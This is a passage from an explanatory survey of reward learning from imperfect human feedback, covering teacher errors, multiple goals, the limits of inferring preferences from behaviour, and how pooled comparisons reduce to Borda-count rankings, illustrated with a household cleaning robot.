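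Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small examples with a synthetic rater. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the rater's answers did not determine what she wanted. The correction also needs a full description of her beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. When her answers do determine what she wants, small errors in that description cause only small errors in the result. They also suggest mixing many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view, which is more practical.

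### Teachers who are still learning

People often start teaching a task without knowing the best way to do it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer by watching someone who is still learning what works. The observer sees the person's own actions, not their ratings of a robot, and the results are purely theoretical.

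The first assumption is only that the person improves, meaning that her average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best action by copying what she did last time. In the simplest setting, where the situation never changes, the observer's total shortfall is at most one unit more than hers.

However, the observer cannot always recover the full reward function. Suppose the owner soaks two pans, then scrubs all the rest. Her behaviour suggests that scrubbing is better, but soaking might be almost as good or might ruin the pans. A robot therefore could not use her behaviour to decide whether to soak the pans if the scrubbing brush broke.

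An observer can learn more if she follows the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. She then still chooses the worse option sometimes, at a rate that depends on how much worse it is. An observer who knows β can work out the difference in reward from that rate, just as a designer can from the owner's comparisons of loud and quiet cleaning. Her early errors matter less as the record grows.

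Both results depend on the person finding out how well each action worked. An owner who never learns that the cloth was dirty will not improve, however long she practises. A robot learning from button presses could sensibly give less weight to a teacher's early labels on a task that is new to her, and ask her about some of them again later.

### Combining different types of feedback

If one kind of feedback is unreliable, another may make up for it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops to learn a single reward function, using a separate formula for each type. For ratings, for example, the method estimates the thresholds at which a person moves from one score to the next, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 7 to 8.

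The researchers then deliberately made some of the formulas wrong by underestimating how noisy the comparisons and demonstrations were, adding random errors to the ratings and misjudging how readily the person would stop the robot. The table shows how much of its original performance the system kept in two small grid worlds.

| Feedback with the fault | Using only that type | Using all four types |
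|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% and 25% | 90% and 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% and 10% | 38% and 50% |
| Ratings | 72% and 51% | 100% and 100% |
| Stops | 35% and 22% | 100% and 90% |
| All four | – | 43% and 50% |

Combining types protected the system well against faults in comparisons, ratings or stops, but not in demonstrations, even though the grid worlds used only one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A likely explanation is that the formula treats every step of a demonstration as a deliberate choice among all the available actions. If it also assumes that the demonstrator is nearly an expert, each clumsy step becomes strong evidence for the wrong reward. Designers should therefore be especially careful about how much skill they assume in a demonstrator.

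These results are averages of ten runs and vary a lot, and all the feedback was simulated. The faults were also separate for each type of feedback, but a single mistaken belief can affect every type. An owner who believes that bleach is good for wood will praise the robot for using it, prefer recordings where it does, and use it herself when she demonstrates. Adding more types of feedback helps only if at least one does not share the mistake, such as a later inspection of the worktop by someone who knows about wood.

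### How real teachers differ from simulated ones

Much of the evidence on correcting mistakes comes from simulated teachers. Researchers can set the error rate exactly, but they then test a correction method only on the kinds of error they thought of.

Cederborg and colleagues compared policy shaping with real and simulated teachers. They asked 26 people to label the actions in videos of Pac-Man, and had a program label the same actions according to one strategy that always won. They set C to 0.7 for everyone. On one board, learners averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the program and 462 with people. On a harder board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

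People did better than the program even though they made mistakes and were silent about 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that this was because people approved of any good move, while the program marked down every winning strategy except its own. But when Sahni and colleagues tested this idea with simulated teachers in a small maze, a teacher that approved of both of the best routes trained the learner more slowly than one that approved of only one. It is therefore still uncertain why people did better in Pac-Man.

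Other comparisons show small average differences between human and simulated feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar rewards, but learners trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human teachers and 78.6 with scripted ones on seven simulated robot data sets. The gap was larger on one of them, a walking task, where the score was 90.8 with human teachers and 108.1 with scripted ones.

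Simulated teachers can therefore be a fair guide to average performance on small tasks, but not to how mistakes cluster. A person may be misled by the same shining worktop repeatedly, and a program that gives wrong labels at random does not reproduce that pattern. A designer can make the simulation more realistic by hiding part of the scene from the program, or by copying the pattern of mistakes that people made in the pilot.

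## Finding out whether a person has one goal or several

Any method that corrects for mistakes has to treat some answers as wrong. If the owner usually picks loud cleaning but sometimes picks quiet, the designer first needs to find out whether the quiet choices are mistakes or correct answers about a different goal.

### Why one person may have several goals

Some teachers split a task into stages, as the people who rewarded the virtual dog for any step on the path may have done. The goal of an early stage is temporary, and the teacher rewards different behaviour once the learner has mastered that stage.

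Circumstances also change what people want. A usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry, as Myers, Bıyık and colleagues point out in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021). Some of Cobot's users wanted different things depending on what was happening in the room.

Preferences can also change over time. People may get bored, as Cobot's users did, or reverse a choice as its date approaches. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110, but after 30 days, some would rather take $100 immediately than wait another day for $110. Shah and colleagues treat this as a bias in planning, but someone else could explain the same choices as the result of two goals, one patient and one impatient.

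People may also have no preference until somebody asks. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference while answering. In their best-known experiments, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then often put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. In a survey, the owner may favour scrubbing if the first question is about germs, and quiet if it is about her child's sleep. Neither answer necessarily reveals what she wanted all along.

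### Building one objective out of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to combine such fragments, which he calls partial preferences, into a single objective. Each one is a comparison, in a person's mental model of some situation, between two possibilities that differ in only one respect. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is an example. A partial goal, such as quiet, might include many of these comparisons.

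His proposal has roughly five steps:

1. Collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. Long or leading questions could create preferences that the person did not have.
2. Give each one a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it.
3. Group similar ones and extend them to new situations, so that a fear of being mugged becomes a general dislike of violence and theft.
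4. Adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer.
5. Put everything on a common scale and add it up.

Suppose the owner gives clean pans a weight of 2 and quiet a weight of 3. Loud scrubbing then scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot should not do it. If she also wishes she worried less about noise, and that wish halves the weight of quiet, the score becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the robot should scrub.

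Armstrong wants a single function because he expects it to stay stable in a powerful system that can modify itself. The procedure constructs this function for a person at a particular time, and he does not think it already exists in anyone's head.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic but raises several objections. The first step may hide much of the difficulty, because the system has to work out which mental model the person was using as well as what she preferred. If the owner says she wants a clean worktop, she may be thinking of germs or only of visible crumbs. People are also unreliable about meta-preferences, and often describe ways of reasoning that would be disastrous for a machine to follow. In the example above, one passing wish about worrying less reversed the decision. The proposal also relies on many hand-designed parts, where large models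 and more computing power might do better.

A commenter on that post suggests that the system could find cases where plausible interpretations of a person's values conflict, and ask the person about them. The author replies that people's answers about unfamiliar cases can be contradictory and poorly thought out. That is a serious problem for decisions about the distant future, but less so for decisions about a kitchen, where the owner knows the options well.

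Critics have also questioned the third step. A person may value conscious experience without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system is conscious. Armstrong accepts that standard machine learning cannot yet fill such gaps.

### Two explanations for the same answers

Before combining goals, a designer has to know that there is more than one. Suppose the owner compares the same two recordings on many evenings and prefers the loud, thorough cleaning 60% of the time. The same figure could result from one goal with random errors or from two goals with no errors. In the second case, she might want thorough cleaning when her child is awake, which is 60% of evenings, and quiet when the child is asleep.

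The designer can separate these explanations by asking her twice on the same evening. If her errors are random and independent, her two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the evening determines her answer, they always match. The table also includes two mixed cases. In one, she wants quiet on 37.5% of evenings and errs in 10% of her answers. In the other, she prefers the loud recording on 20% of evenings and picks at random on the rest because she has no preference.

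| Explanation | Agreement between two answers on one evening | Agreement between answers on different evenings |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, random errors | 52% | 52% |
| Two goals, no errors | 100% | 52% |
| Two goals, 10% errors | 82% | 52% |
| Often no preference, but forced to choose | 60% | 52% |

The test needs only a few evenings to separate the extreme cases. If she has one goal and makes random errors, the chance that her answers agree on all ten evenings is 0.52¹⁰, or about one in 700. Distinguishing 52% from 60% takes far more evenings.

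High agreement can also have other causes. She may remember her first answer and repeat it, so the designer should ask other questions in between. She may always pick the recording on the left, so the designer should swap their positions when repeating the question. She may also make the same mistake all evening because the kitchen is dark or a phone call distracts her. If her answers agree much more within evenings than between them, something about the evening affects them, but it might be a goal or a mistake that lasts all evening.

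### Which data help

The repeated-question test works only if the log links each answer to a person and an occasion. Without those links, all four explanations in the table produce the same record of 60 votes for one recording and 40 for the other. The same problem arises when a company pools many users' answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research showing that if groups of users have systematically different preferences, two-way comparisons can mix those preferences so that they cannot be separated without further structure.

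One remedy is to allow a third answer, such as "no preference". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement in comparison data comes from lasting differences, from ties and other non-answers that a forced choice hides, or from both. In the last row of the table, the owner would use a "no preference" button on 80% of evenings, while an owner with two clear goals would rarely need it.

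Someone who is torn between two options may also press that button, although she is not indifferent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that representing people's values with a utility function, which gives every outcome a single number, neglects the possibility that some values have no common measure. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from being torn. If the owner is indifferent between scrubbing and quiet, offering to finish the scrubbing five minutes sooner should make her prefer scrubbing, but if she is torn, it probably won't.

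*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) analyses a model of people who cannot rank every option. Everyone agrees on an order, but some people can narrow the options down to the best one, while others cannot decide between the top two, the top three or more. Those who cannot decide pick whichever of their remaining options stands out most. If the best option stands out most, everyone picks it and the designer learns nothing. If the worst option stands out most and the best stands out least, with the others in reverse order between them, each person picks the worst option she cannot rule out. Her choice reveals her type, meaning how many options she was undecided between. This reverse order is both necessary and sufficient to identify everyone's type. For the kitchen robot, this suggests giving the most prominent place on the screen to the option the designer expects the owner to like least,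 then seeing whether she still avoids it.

The designer can also ask for reasons. "I chose this one because she's asleep" identifies a circumstance that would take weeks to find from the answers alone. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) gives conditions for using what people say to sort them into types before analysing what they do. A person's type must stay the same between the survey and the real choice, and people of different types must give distinguishable answers. The second condition fails if someone with little taste for work gives the same answers as an enthusiast to make a good impression. Similarly, an owner who cares little about hygiene might claim to value it when asked why she chose the spotless kitchen.

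### Recovering several rewards from rankings

Rankings can contain information that separate comparisons lose. Suppose there are three recordings, of loud, moderate and quiet cleaning. The owner ranks them loud, moderate, quiet on half of all evenings and in reverse order on the other half. Her husband picks at random. If the designer asks each of them about one pair per evening, both people's answers split 50–50 on every pair. But if the designer asks for the best of the three, the owner never chooses moderate cleaning, and her husband chooses it a third of the time.

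*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which the value of each option varies along a bell curve. The values may be correlated, as when quiet cleaning becomes more attractive on the same evenings that loud cleaning becomes less attractive. The designer cannot learn these correlations from comparisons between two options, however many they collect, but can learn them from best-of-three choices.

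Myers and colleagues used full rankings to recover several reward functions. In their model, each reward function applies with some probability, and the learner isn't told which one produced a given ranking. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a second favourite from what remains, and so on, with the Boltzmann formula giving the probability of each choice. If three recordings have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, she picks the best first with probability 0.67 and then the second best with probability 0.73, so she ranks all three correctly 49% of the time. The learner looks for the reward functions and probabilities that best explain all the rankings.

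It follows from an earlier theorem that M reward functions, one for each goal, are generically identifiable from rankings of K items if M is no larger than ((K − 2)/2)!, with the fraction rounded down before taking the factorial. Generically identifiable means that, apart from rare exceptions, unlimited data would determine the reward functions. Rankings of six items are therefore enough for two goals, and rankings of eight are enough for six. This condition is sufficient, but shorter rankings may sometimes be enough too.

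Myers and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons cannot identify a person's goals in general, because different sets of goals sometimes produce the same answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later qualified this in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proving that two Bradley-Terry reward functions are generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen case would almost never be one.

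This still requires at least five recordings, because with fewer there are more unknowns than frequencies. With n recordings, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each gives one frequency. Each of the two goals has n − 1 reward differences, and the share of evenings on which each goal applies adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Three recordings give 3 frequencies for 5 unknowns, four give 6 for 7, and five give 10 for 9. The result also depends on people following the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With a limited number of answers from a real person, a small departure from the formula could look like a second goal.

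In simulations, Myers and colleagues created 100 pairs of artificial teachers, gave the two teachers in each pair different reward functions, and had each pair rank six items 15 times. As the rankings accumulated, the typical error fell for a learner that assumed two reward functions but stayed roughly constant for a learner that assumed one.

They then ran two online studies with people:

- **One person with two tasks.** Twenty-four people ranked recordings of a simulated spacecraft. Before each ranking, the screen told them to judge either how softly it landed or how long it stayed in the air. One of the two instructions had a 60% chance of appearing and the other 40%. The learner did not receive these instructions.
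- **Two people with different tastes.** Thirteen pairs of people ranked video clips of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf was for fruit but was full, the top one held cooked meals and the bottom one held toys. The learner had no information about which person had given each ranking.

These studies mainly tested whether the learner could ask fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones. In the spacecraft task, it did as well with 9 or 10 chosen rankings as with 15 random ones. In the banana task, it needed about 10% fewer.

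The spacecraft study shows that a learner can use one person's unlabelled rankings for two tasks, but the researchers assigned both tasks, so it does not show how often people have two goals of their own or whether those goals would differ as much as landing and staying aloft. The designer must also specify the number of goals in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers, but a model with more goals will fit the existing answers at least as well even if the extra goals are spurious. A designer should therefore check which model best predicts answers that were not used to fit the models.

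Ranking six recordings takes much longer than pressing a button, and the person's goal must stay the same throughout. For the household robot, it would make sense to ask for a few rankings during the pilot and rely on shorter questions later.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even knowing exactly what the owner would do and answer in every situation would not be enough for the designer to determine what she wants. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the decision process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce it.

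The table shows five compatible pairs for an owner who scrubs the pans when her child is awake and usually leaves them when the child is asleep.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Pursues her goals fairly well, with ordinary human mistakes | Positive for clean pans and for quiet while her child sleeps |
| Ignores the reward function and does whatever the owner in fact does | Zero for everything |
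| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, then acts like the planner in the top row | Negative for clean pans and for quiet while her child sleeps |

Their argument has four steps:

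1. **Any reward function is possible.** For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Observation therefore rules out no reward function at all. Whatever the learner then does, there is a possible reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.
2. **Absurd explanations can be very simple.** A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, as scientists do with theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any compatible pair contains enough information to compute the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn that behaviour into one of the three trivial pairs in the middle of the table. The trivial pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair of all.
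3. **The opposite goals are about as simple as the real ones.** Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an owner who wants clean pans from one who wants dirty pans and is bad at getting them.
4. **The sensible explanation is probably longer.** It has to specify each human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

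The first three steps are proofs, but the second and third assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the fourth step. They support it partly by noting that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and partly by noting that people have long tried and failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

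Critics of the fourth step argue that a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, so a search for simplicity would find the person's real goals on the way. They add that the original argument would also seem to stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe, since a trivial "law" could list everything that happens. Armstrong replies that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to predicting behaviour. Dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes is an additional task, he argues, and the sensible pair needs extra information to specify which actions are mistakes.

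The critics are right that nobody has proved the fourth step, but the third step is enough to cause trouble. A difference of a few symbols is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants a clean kitchen or a dirty one.

The theorem also limits what the repeated-question test can show. Suppose the owner always prefers loud cleaning on some evenings and quiet cleaning on others. The test rules out independent random errors, but she might have two goals, or one goal and a mistake she repeats whenever she is tired. These explanations divide the same behaviour differently between a planner and a reward function, so asking her more often will not show which is correct.

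### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. The learner cannot get these from observation. Even when the owner says she wants quiet, the learner has to assume she means it. Armstrong accepts that a designer could easily rule out the absurd pairs in the table, but expects others nearly as bad to replace them.

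Designers already make such assumptions. The Boltzmann formula assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out the owner who wants dirty pans. Designers can learn even more from a more accurate assumption about bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour does not show which she prefers. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the danger.

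The difficulty is in knowing which biases a person has. Shah and colleagues tried to learn them instead of assuming them. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, and tested two ways of avoiding the problem that any reward function can fit:

- **Use tasks with known goals.** The network first learns how the person plans in tasks where the designer already has the reward function. It then uses what it has learned to infer the person's goals in other tasks.
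- **Assume that the person is close to rational.** The network starts out imitating a perfect planner, then adjusts its picture of the person's biases and goals together.

Both approaches assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues tested them on simulated people in small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by immediate rewards. The researchers tested each type with and without random noise in its choices. The table shows how much of the highest possible reward a learner could earn by acting on the goals it inferred, averaged over the six types.

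| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Start from perfect planning, then adjust | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assume near-perfect planning, with exact calculation | 96% | 48% | 72% |

When the researchers removed the fourth method's initial assumption of rationality, its average fell to about 3%, as expected from the theorem.

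Learning biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the first four methods use a neural network that plans only approximately, while the fifth plans exactly. With people whose choices had no noise, the exact method did best, even though its assumption was wrong for most of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this only for people whose choices had no noise, since the exact method did far worse with the others. An exact method that allowed for noise might do well with both groups.

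The method that used known goals learned from 7,000 examples of behaviour, more than any household could provide. A designer can still use the idea on a small scale. Suppose the owner judges some pairs of recordings where inspecting the kitchen shows the right answer, and she is right 90% of the time. If she then splits 60–40 on the loud and quiet recordings, her usual error rate cannot explain the split. Either the two recordings are nearly equal in value to her, or her answer depends on something that changes from evening to evening. The repeated-question test can then help show which. This comparison works only if the checked pairs are about as hard to judge as the others, and people's biases about hygiene may differ from their biases about noise.

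### Testing for bias by intervening

An observer can also change something and see how the person reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from how well each one works. The observer records her choices but not the results.

Biechy and colleagues first consider a fixed bias in how a person perceives results. For example, a dishwasher's quick programme might work 50% of the time. Its owner always notices when it works but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, so to her it seems to work on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of runs. She will therefore choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the programme worked 70% of the time. They prove that no analysis of her choices, however long the record, can distinguish these two cases better than guessing. An observer who also sees the real results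 can distinguish them, which gives the designer another reason to inspect the kitchen.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. The more confident she is that a programme works, the more readily she dismisses its failures. An observer can test for this by making her favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person will soon give it up, but a person with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it.

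In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to reach the researchers' target, at which an observer could classify about 95% of people correctly if the two types were equally common. A version that waited for the person to choose the option took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased people, an average of 9.6 compared with 16.1.

The same test can fail to identify a fixed bias. If the person sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forcing failures does not help. Nobody has yet shown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

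Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people, and they warn that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive in practice. They say that designers should never fabricate results and that any real test would need the person's consent and low stakes. A person may also stop choosing an option out of annoyance, or keep choosing it because she rightly believes the failures are a fluke.

For the household robot, the designer can intervene more honestly by changing the circumstances in the question. The owner could compare the same two recordings twice, first imagining that her child is awake and then that the child is asleep. If she reverses her answer each time the designer repeats this, whether the child is asleep probably matters to her. But she might be giving the answer she thinks a considerate parent should give, so the designer should also check whether she makes the same choice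 on an ordinary evening, when nobody has mentioned the child.

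## Judging whether several goals can be merged into one reward

Suppose the owner has two goals, one for the day and one for when her child is asleep. The designer may want to merge them into a single reward function, because one number keeps the learning simple. Merging can fail because no reward function expresses what she wants, because her feedback doesn't reveal it, or because she hasn't decided how to trade off her goals. In the example below, she has decided and a suitable reward function exists, but her feedback still misleads the robot.

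### Three behaviours and a sleeping child

The robot can scrub with a noisy machine (A), wipe by hand (B) or stay on its charger (C). Six in ten jobs fall during the day, and the other four fall while the child sleeps. The designer shows the owner pairs of recordings at random times without noting whether the child is asleep. The owner always picks the behaviour that is worth more to her at that moment.

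| Behaviour | Worth by day (60%) | Worth while the child sleeps (40%) | Average worth | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: noisy scrubbing | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B: wiping by hand | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| C: staying on the charger | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |

A user ranks three options A, B, C by day and C, B, A while the child sleeps. She makes 60% of her comparisons by day, so A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.27, B 0 and C −0.27, so a robot that maximises this reward will always use A, the noisy machine. It earns an average of 0.6, the same as if it picked among the three at random.

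A robot that cannot detect the child would do best to wipe by hand every time, for an average of 0.8. With a sensor, it could scrub by day and stay on its charger while the child sleeps, for an average of 1.0. So the robot loses 0.2 because it cannot tell the two situations apart, and another 0.2 because each answer shows which behaviour she preferred but not by how much. A beats B by 0.2 during the day and loses to it by 0.8 while the child sleeps, yet every answer counts as one vote.

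The same thing can happen when no person is involved. *AnyRank* (2026) compares robot control programs by their measured scores. One program scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest, and another always scores 0.85. The erratic program wins 70% of the comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first even though its average score is only 0.7. More data only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

### What pooled comparisons measure

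*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the data omit a circumstance like the sleeping child, a reward model ranks the options by their *Borda count*. This voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. If each situation counts as a voter, weighted by how often it occurs, A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, B gets 1 and C gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

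At the best fit, the average win rate the formula predicts for each option equals that option's win rate in the data. The predicted win rate rises with the option's reward, so sorting the options by reward gives the same order as sorting them by wins. The Borda count uses only positions, so B earns one point for coming second, whether its value is 0.8 or 0.1.

The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that each pair is equally likely to be shown, and that the reward model can give any score to any option. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that designers have only a sparse sample of comparisons, from which the reward model has to generalise to new requests and answers. The Borda count therefore indicates the ranking that reward models tend to learn, but a particular model may rank some options differently.

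The ranking also depends on which recordings the designer includes. Suppose the designer adds a fourth behaviour, D, a slow and careless wipe that is always worth 0.5. B beats D every time, but A beats D only by day. B now wins two thirds of its comparisons and A still wins 60%, so B moves into first place, although the owner's opinion of A and B has not changed. If D appears less than half as often as each of the others, A stays first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which raising one option's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others.

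In the version with four behaviours, A still beats every rival head to head, so it is a Condorcet winner in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the failure to pick such a winner among the known defects of the Borda count. Here the defect helps the owner, since B is better on average. If B were worth only 0.55, the defect would hurt her, because the ranking would stay the same but A would have the higher average.

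### When the ranking matches the averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the learned order matches the order of the averages. The circumstance must shift each option's value by an amount drawn independently from the same distribution, whose shape is only mildly restricted. Small random changes of mood might meet this condition. The sleeping child example does not, because the child's being asleep leaves B's value unchanged and moves A and C in opposite directions.

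Outside that condition, no algorithm can always recover the averages from such comparisons. Suppose wiping by hand were worth 0.3 in both situations instead of 0.8. The owner would give the same answers, since B would still come second each time, but A would now have the highest average. The robot therefore cannot tell from the answers whether it should scrub or wipe.

That argument relies on her always picking the better option. If she errs as the Boltzmann formula describes, how often she errs shows how strongly she feels. With β = 5, she picks A over B on 73% of daytime occasions, when little is at stake, and B over A on 98% of occasions while the child sleeps. Pooling these answers gives A only 45% of the votes against B, and B comes first overall. Above a β of about 10, she is so consistent that A comes first again, which means a careful teacher can produce a worse pooled ranking than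 a careless one.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds the same pattern in the worst case. When β is large, the best behaviour can have an average value at least about β times that of the behaviour standard RLHF selects. For Nash learning from human feedback, a method that treats the choice as a game between two players, the figure is about half that. These figures apply to the least favourable mix of preferences, so they do not predict the loss in an ordinary household like the one in the example above, which loses a quarter of the achievable average.

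To use the information in people's errors, a designer has to ask the same person about the same task more than once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes earlier work showing that one comparison per user cannot recover the average value across a population, and studies how many repetitions would be enough. For the robot, the designer has to repeat the question on the same evening, with the child in the same state.

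Pooling preserves some of what the owner wants, whatever the designer does. If one behaviour is better than another in every situation, it also beats every rival that the worse one beats, so its Borda count is higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this to learn safety from people who disagree about other things. If an owner dislikes broken glasses day and night, the robot will learn not to break them, even if it learns the wrong thing about noise from her pooled answers.

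The pooled answers can also indicate that a single reward doesn't fit them. In the example, the odds that A beats B are 1.5 to 1, as are the odds that B beats C. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that A beats C should then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%, but the owner picks A only 60% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, a single reward fits the choices exactly if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every loop of options. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a habit such as favouring short answers can fit a single reward perfectly without being what the person would want on reflection.

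Pooling several people's answers leaves out who gave each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The majority's slight annoyance outweighs the minority's large need, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. People who understand how the answers are combined also have a reason to lie. A teenager who wants option A and sees option B as its only serious rival can help A by falsely ranking B last.

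### Learning a spread instead of a single number

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest *distributional preference learning*, which gives each option a range of possible rewards. One version learns an average and a variance for each option, and the other learns the probability of each of several fixed reward levels. Both are fitted to predict people's choices as well as possible. The width of a range represents how much the reward varies between situations or raters, so more data won't necessarily narrow it.

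The ranges lead to a measure called r², the share of all variation in reward that comes from differences between the options. With the true values from the kitchen, the three averages have a variance of about 0.027, and the variance within each option averages 0.16. So r² is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.16), or about 0.14, and the other 86% of the variation comes from whether the child is asleep.

A designer can make the robot cautious by having it judge each option by the low end of its range. A and C are sometimes worth nothing and B is always worth 0.8, so the cautious robot wipes by hand. But it would still choose B if B were always worth 0.3, which is half of A's average value. The method also has to learn the ranges from the same limited comparisons, and its formula treats the values of two options as independent, although A and C depend on the same sleeping child.

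The researchers tested the idea on a public collection of conversations with a chat assistant. Raters had judged half of the answer pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Training one reward model on all the pairs hides which question the rater was answering. The researchers then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. They also checked how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

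| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single number | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

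The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously. Without this caution, both distributional models chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The cautious versions judged each answer by the point that 99% of its range lies above, which penalises an answer that looks excellent for helpfulness but terrible for harm. Their agreement was about two percentage points lower than that of the ordinary model trained on the same data. The researchers tested how the reward models score prepared answers, but did not train an assistant with them.

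The r² measure did detect the mixture, as it was lower on the combined data than on either dataset alone. For the average-and-variance version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the version with fixed levels, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 can indicate one goal or two, depending on the version, a designer needs to compare the result with one from data known to have a single goal.

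### When one number is enough in principle

One reward function is enough in the kitchen once the state includes whether the child is asleep. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes single rewards but accepts that adding circumstances to the state works whenever they change how much each goal matters.

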